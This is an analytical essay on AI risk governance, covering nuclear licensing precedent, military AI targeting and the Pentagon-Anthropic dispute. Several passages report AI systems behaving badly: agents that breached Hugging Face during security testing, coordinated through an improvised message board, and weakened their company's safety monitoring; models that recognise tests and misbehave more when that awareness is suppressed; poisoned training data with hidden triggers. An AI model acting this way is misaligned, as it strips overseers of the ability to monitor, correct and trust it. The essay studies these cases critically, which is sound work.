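The race argument has since spread to the nuclear industry, which supplied the precedent. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes AI companies asking for 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to take no more than 18 months to decide any application to build and run a new reactor, even if the design had no safety record. The order called two radiation rules unscientific and told the NRC to consult the defence and energy departments on exposure limits. A companion order cited "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". Under a separate pilot programme, the Department of Energy can authorise some reactors that have no NRC licence.

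The first disputed rule is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is free of risk. On this assumption, giving a million people one millisievert each causes as many cancers as giving 10,000 people 100 millisieverts each. The other rule, known as ALARA, requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". They must reduce doses even below the legal limit, until the cost of reducing them further becomes unreasonable.

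Supporters of reform have a scientific point, because the evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts is weak or inconclusive, and cells can repair some of the damage. The nuclear advocate Hargraves argues that regulators increased public fear without reducing harm when they cut the limit from 2 millisieverts a day in 1934 to 1 millisievert a year. According to *Ethics of international radiation protection system*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, the international body that recommends dose limits considers the linear model prudent even if it overstates the risk. The post also criticizes the US government for cutting its funding for low-dose research from about $20 million a year to nothing between 2010 and 2014.

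Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have examined the competing studies and kept the linear model because the alternatives lack good human data. They add that ALARA already takes cost into account and that regulators can correct overcautious practice without abandoning the principle. This is a sound case for a cautious default, but it does not show that the default is correct.

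The order is also awkward for the critics. They want democratic institutions to decide how much risk the public should accept, but here an elected president overruled a commission of appointed experts whose independence they defend. They can answer that an executive order bypasses the deliberation they have in mind. They can also say that the effect of low doses of radiation is something to be measured, a task Starr left to experts. A president may decide that the country should accept more cancers in return for more electricity, but has no special authority on how many cancers a dose will cause.

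Objections to the linear model are much older than the demand for data centres, so the AI race probably made an existing campaign more urgent. But the race does change who benefits from nuclear power. People have accepted its risks partly because it supplies their homes. If a reactor serves only a data centre, its neighbours bear the risk while a company gets the electricity, although the grid may be spared from having to supply the data centre.

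Companies including Microsoft and Westinghouse also offer language models that help draft licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf object that an operator comes to understand its plant by working out why it is safe. Using a model to draft the safety argument may save time by cutting short the work that licensing is meant to make people do.

### What the older methods can miss

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the threshold for AI because models fail in ways that people do not. Nuclear regulators did make a similar comparison, since one of the NRC's goals was that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than other practical ways of generating electricity. Its advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. By the same reasoning, a regulator should ask what an AI system would replace, since rejecting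 a flawed system may leave a more harmful procedure in place.

A more serious difficulty is that conventional testing assumes a system will behave in service much as it did in the test. CNAS explains that a trained model may not, because it can learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. No test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed the error, and making the agent more capable would only have made it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

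Some models also recognise tests. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often.

Khlaaf and Myers West treat worries about a model's goals as speculative and separate from safety. This view is hard to defend when experiments can reveal that a model has the wrong goal. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, engineers will underestimate its failure rate and may assign it too high an integrity level. A strict pass mark could worsen the problem, since CNAS warns that developers may train models to hide signs of bad intent if government buyers penalise those signs.

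When safety engineers cannot trust a component, they surround it with independent barriers or keep it out of critical systems. The critics can therefore accept everything CNAS says about misalignment and conclude that the armed forces should use these models less. They would still need alignment research to know which failures the barriers must withstand.

Khlaaf and Myers West rely on some of the race logic they reject when they warn that lower safety thresholds may be what puts the United States at a disadvantage against China. This is a sensible argument to make to Pentagon officials, because an adversary could exploit an insecure model. But an official persuaded only by this argument would have no objection to a reckless deployment that gave the United States an advantage. Their appeal to international humanitarian law is stronger, because the duty to spare civilians applies regardless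 of which country is ahead.

### Two accounts of the agent incidents

The disagreement over methods became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the breach happened during security testing. Khlaaf thinks ordinary security would have contained it. She told Democracy Now! that companies had told their models to carry out cyberattacks as part of testing and had run them in a "very insecure environment". She argued that talk of rogue AI shifts the blame from a company to its product.

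Much of OpenAI's account is compatible with hers, but the company evidently thought it needed to correct the agents' behaviour as well as strengthen security. Kovacs's *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and that OpenAI planned to train its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. Researchers cited in Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) likewise said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

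Khlaaf's explanation is less convincing for two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents in both cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Khlaaf is right to hold the company responsible for what its agents do. But her statement that AI "only does what we tell it to do" does little to help an engineer predict how an agent will interpret an instruction.

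### The companies propose limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

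Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. CNAS regards this training as a source of misalignment because it reinforces any shortcut that scores well. A limit based on perplexity could therefore encourage some of the misaligned behaviour that limits are needed to address.

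A ceiling on capability could still be useful where nobody can estimate the chance of an accident, just as a speed limit is useful without an estimate of each driver's risk. But it is not the risk threshold the critics want. Perplexity doesn't measure how many people a model might harm in a hospital or a war, and the word "adequate" doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

The exchange largely supports Khlaaf and Myers West on the question of who decides. Two companies are debating which measure to use, and under OpenAI's proposal the companies would also agree on the limits. Legislators could take up the idea and have a public body set the limits instead. That body would have to work much faster than the NRC, which took seven years to go from its advisers' first letter to a final policy.

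## AI in military targeting and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When governments began writing rules for advanced AI, they worried that a model might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that this hypothetical danger distracted policymakers from the AI that armed forces were already using to watch people and choose targets. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model reached that threshold at the time, so the rule did not cover the models that contractors were adapting for the battlefield.

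This is a fair criticism of the order. But a government can regulate targeting and still worry about epidemics, and it can't reasonably wait for the first AI-assisted epidemic before acting.

### Are commercial models fit for military use?

Khlaaf and her co-authors have two reasons for thinking they are not. One is that the models can leak personal data. Companies train foundation models on people's posts, photographs and browsing records, and an attacker can recover some of this material by querying a model and studying its outputs. A hostile state could therefore use a commercial model to learn about another country's citizens and decide whom to target.

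The evidence for that last step is weak. An intelligence service can buy or scrape much of the same data directly. In one of the paper's examples, someone used facial recognition to find web pages about a stranger and gave them to a language model, which identified the stranger's name and job. The model used pages the person had supplied, so removing personal data from its training would probably not have helped.

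Security is the stronger reason. Anyone who can edit a web page may be able to plant text in a future model's training data, and that text can make the model misbehave when a particular trigger later appears in its input. The workers who rate a model's answers during training could do similar damage. Builders of military systems normally document where every component came from, but nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the internet. The US Navy's chief information officer had already warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities".

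Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their systems, and personal data, separate from commercial models. Governments would then have to build models from data they can trace, or do without them. Either choice would have serious drawbacks. Much of commercial models' ability comes from the breadth of their training data, so a model trained only on vetted material might well make more mistakes, for instance when translating an unfamiliar dialect. The three authors concede that a military-only model would still be inaccurate and could still leak its data, and they ask governments to find out whether such models are feasible.

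The paper's technical claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data has become hard to believe since models produced new mathematical proofs in 2026. The security argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a more capable model with a hidden trigger is more useful to whoever planted the trigger.

### A fictional strike in six stages

In July 2026 AI Now and Airwars, an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, published an illustrated story called *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The story divides the sequence into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. The events are fictional, but its makers say advanced militaries already use the technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

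An army watching a town across the border relies on a decision support system, software that recommends actions for a person to approve or reject. Over a month, algorithms scanning satellite images flag twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre. The army tracks every phone that enters the area. Software translates a text message from one phone as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

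Telephone records link the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man. A system that scores residents from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of belonging to the opposing army gives him a seven, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the reasons. Christo has shared some ambiguous posts, called members of the opposing army six times in two weeks, and travelled near one of its bases three times. A baker who supplied the base might have a similar record. The analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. A drone's software then recognises trucks, crates and four "military-aged males" at the centre, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy can leave.

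### How errors add up

"These systems build off of each other," Khlaaf told Democracy Now!, so one algorithm's mistake becomes part of another's input. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six steps is right 90 per cent of the time, that errors occur independently, and that any error spoils the result. The chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't change that figure, but one who checks every step against separate evidence and corrects four errors in five raises the accuracy of each step to 98 per cent and of the whole chain to 89 per cent.

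Some steps instead act as filters that a suspect must pass before an attack goes ahead, and adding a step of this kind reduces wrongful strikes. In another hypothetical example, a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are fighters, and a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians.

| Independent tests applied | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Civilian share |
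|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 99% |
| One | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| Two | 81 | 99 | 55% |
| Three | 73 | 10 | 12% |

After one test, eleven of every twelve people on the list are civilians, because the town has so many more civilians than fighters. Two more tests remove nearly all the civilians if each uses unrelated evidence. A second test based on the same phone records would tend to flag the same people. The extra tests also drop 17 fighters from the list, which gives a commander in a hurry a reason to skip those tests.

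In July 2026, three members of the House of Representatives proposed a check of this kind, a bill that would require the armed forces to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help catch software errors, but it would help much less if the second source relies on the same outdated record.

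### What a person's approval is worth

The military usually replies that people make the final decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has also said that humans decide what to shoot and when.

Khlaaf answers that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Users learn to stop checking a system that is usually right. Checking also takes time, and a user who wrongly overrules the machine may have to explain why. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly identifies over-reliance on these systems as the main danger, but it also describes a better arrangement, in which software handles technical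 detail so that people have more time for questions such as whether an attack is lawful.

Recent practice does not suggest that people are getting more time to make targeting decisions. The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that it has more than 50,000 users, and also stressed faster targeting (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, 20 soldiers using Maven in an exercise matched the targeting workload of 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The army then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Many such decisions are presumably minor, but 72 seconds is not long enough to find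 out what a person does for a living.

A person can also exercise judgement earlier. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a commander who decides in advance where a system may operate, what it may attack, how confident it must be and when it must abort, and questions whether an exhausted operator who clicks "approve" in the last seconds adds anything. This is a good argument where a machine can easily apply the limits, as in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. It works less well in a town, where an instruction to attack only fighters leaves the machine with the hardest task, identifying who is a fighter.

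Witnesses warned in Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI targeting, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), apparently the notice for the same hearing, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Human Rights Watch had argued in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that an army which deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for neglecting precautions.

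American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not expressly limit where they may use AI. A Senate panel has approved rules that would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Investigators could then at least see what information an operator had when approving a target.

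### Evidence from Gaza, Iraq, Somalia and Iran

The most detailed account of automated targeting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. The officers' accounts closely match descriptions of automation bias, but they cannot show how many people died because Lavender was wrong and how many because commanders had accepted high civilian losses. Neither system is a foundation model, as *Mind the Gap* acknowledges.

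Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In her retelling, a model mistranslated a reference to a "payment" as "payload", and people went onto a target list as a result before someone noticed the mistake. The case is good evidence that these models make dangerous errors in real operations and that human review sometimes catches them, but nobody outside the Israeli army knows how many such errors reviewers missed.

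According to Airwars, the United States has admitted one civilian casualty from strikes in Iraq on targets that Project Maven helped identify. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was standing metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. The admission establishes that AI contributed to an attack that killed a civilian, but not that the software misidentified the car, since poor precautions after a correct identification could have had the same result.

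The same difficulty arose in the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The software had found a real vehicle, and a person decided that it was a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never published the results of a second review. If militaries dismiss such claims too readily, they will not learn how often their targeting fails.

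Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The increase undercuts the promise that AI would make American strikes more precise, but it is only weak evidence that Maven caused the additional harm, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia nine months earlier.

The deadliest case occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, when American forces struck an elementary school in Minab and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them young girls, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*. Journalists initially asked whether Anthropic's Claude had chosen the school, but Khlaaf said in August that AI's role remained unclear.

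Later accounts point to an outdated record. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls it a human error, though it says AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in some part of the work. An essay reposted by the Dutch group Palestina Komitee cites CNN's report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military. Satellite images show that the building had become a school by 2016.

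If so, a more accurate model might not have saved the school, since it could have relied on the same entry. The essay blames people who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners working at an ordinary pace relied on outdated maps and databases. But a faster system can act on many more bad records before anyone finds them. RUSI adds that the government had gutted the offices meant to prevent civilian harm.

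Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of these systems was 30 to 60 per cent, little different from indiscriminate targeting, but she named no test or task. The range resembles figures in *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, who reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to around 30 per cent in snow. If Khlaaf's range comes from that article, it measures how accurately Maven recognised images some years ago, not how well Claude translates a message or what share of strikes hit the wrong people.

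### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The critics often describe the state and the AI industry as partners who both gain from the race, but Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In a contract dispute that month, Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems, and signed a contract with OpenAI.

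In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

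The dispute fits poorly with a simple theory that AI companies and the government share interests. A leading company gave up military business, and the government tried to keep one of the country's best models out of defence work. Lee (2026) reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Hegseth was meanwhile telling senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI. Officials evidently cared more about controlling the terms of use than about having every available advantage over China.

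The critics can reply that the industry as a whole lost very little. The Pentagon could punish one supplier because another was ready to replace it, so competition weakened the only limits available. Those limits were also narrow. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons, but Khlaaf calls the difference between these and decision support "pretty superficial in practice", because a hurried operator may approve whatever the software recommends. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans also did not protect foreigners, who are far more likely to be on American target lists. Khlaaf said in August that the Pentagon had confirmed using Claude for targeting through Maven.

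The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Mind the Gap* had raised a similar concern, warning that people in a commercial model's supply chain could tamper with the model. But that concern applies to any commercial developer. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, another outside supplier, which suggests that it objected mainly to Anthropic's conditions.

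Both sides' positions also challenge the critics' belief that accountable public bodies should make the rules. A contractor that decides how an army may fight exercises a kind of private power the critics usually oppose. But the Pentagon was defending its own freedom to act in an area where Congress had set few limits. The July bill and the Senate panel's rules would at least let elected legislators make part of the decision.

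In June the government also intervened in Anthropic's commercial business. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now licenses the most capable models in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

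Officials took the companies' best products off the market for 19 days, so it is hard to describe the companies as shielded from the state. The intervention fits the critics' complaint about public accountability much better. As of early November, the administration would not disclose how its AI testing framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So outsiders could not judge what officials tested the models for, or how well.
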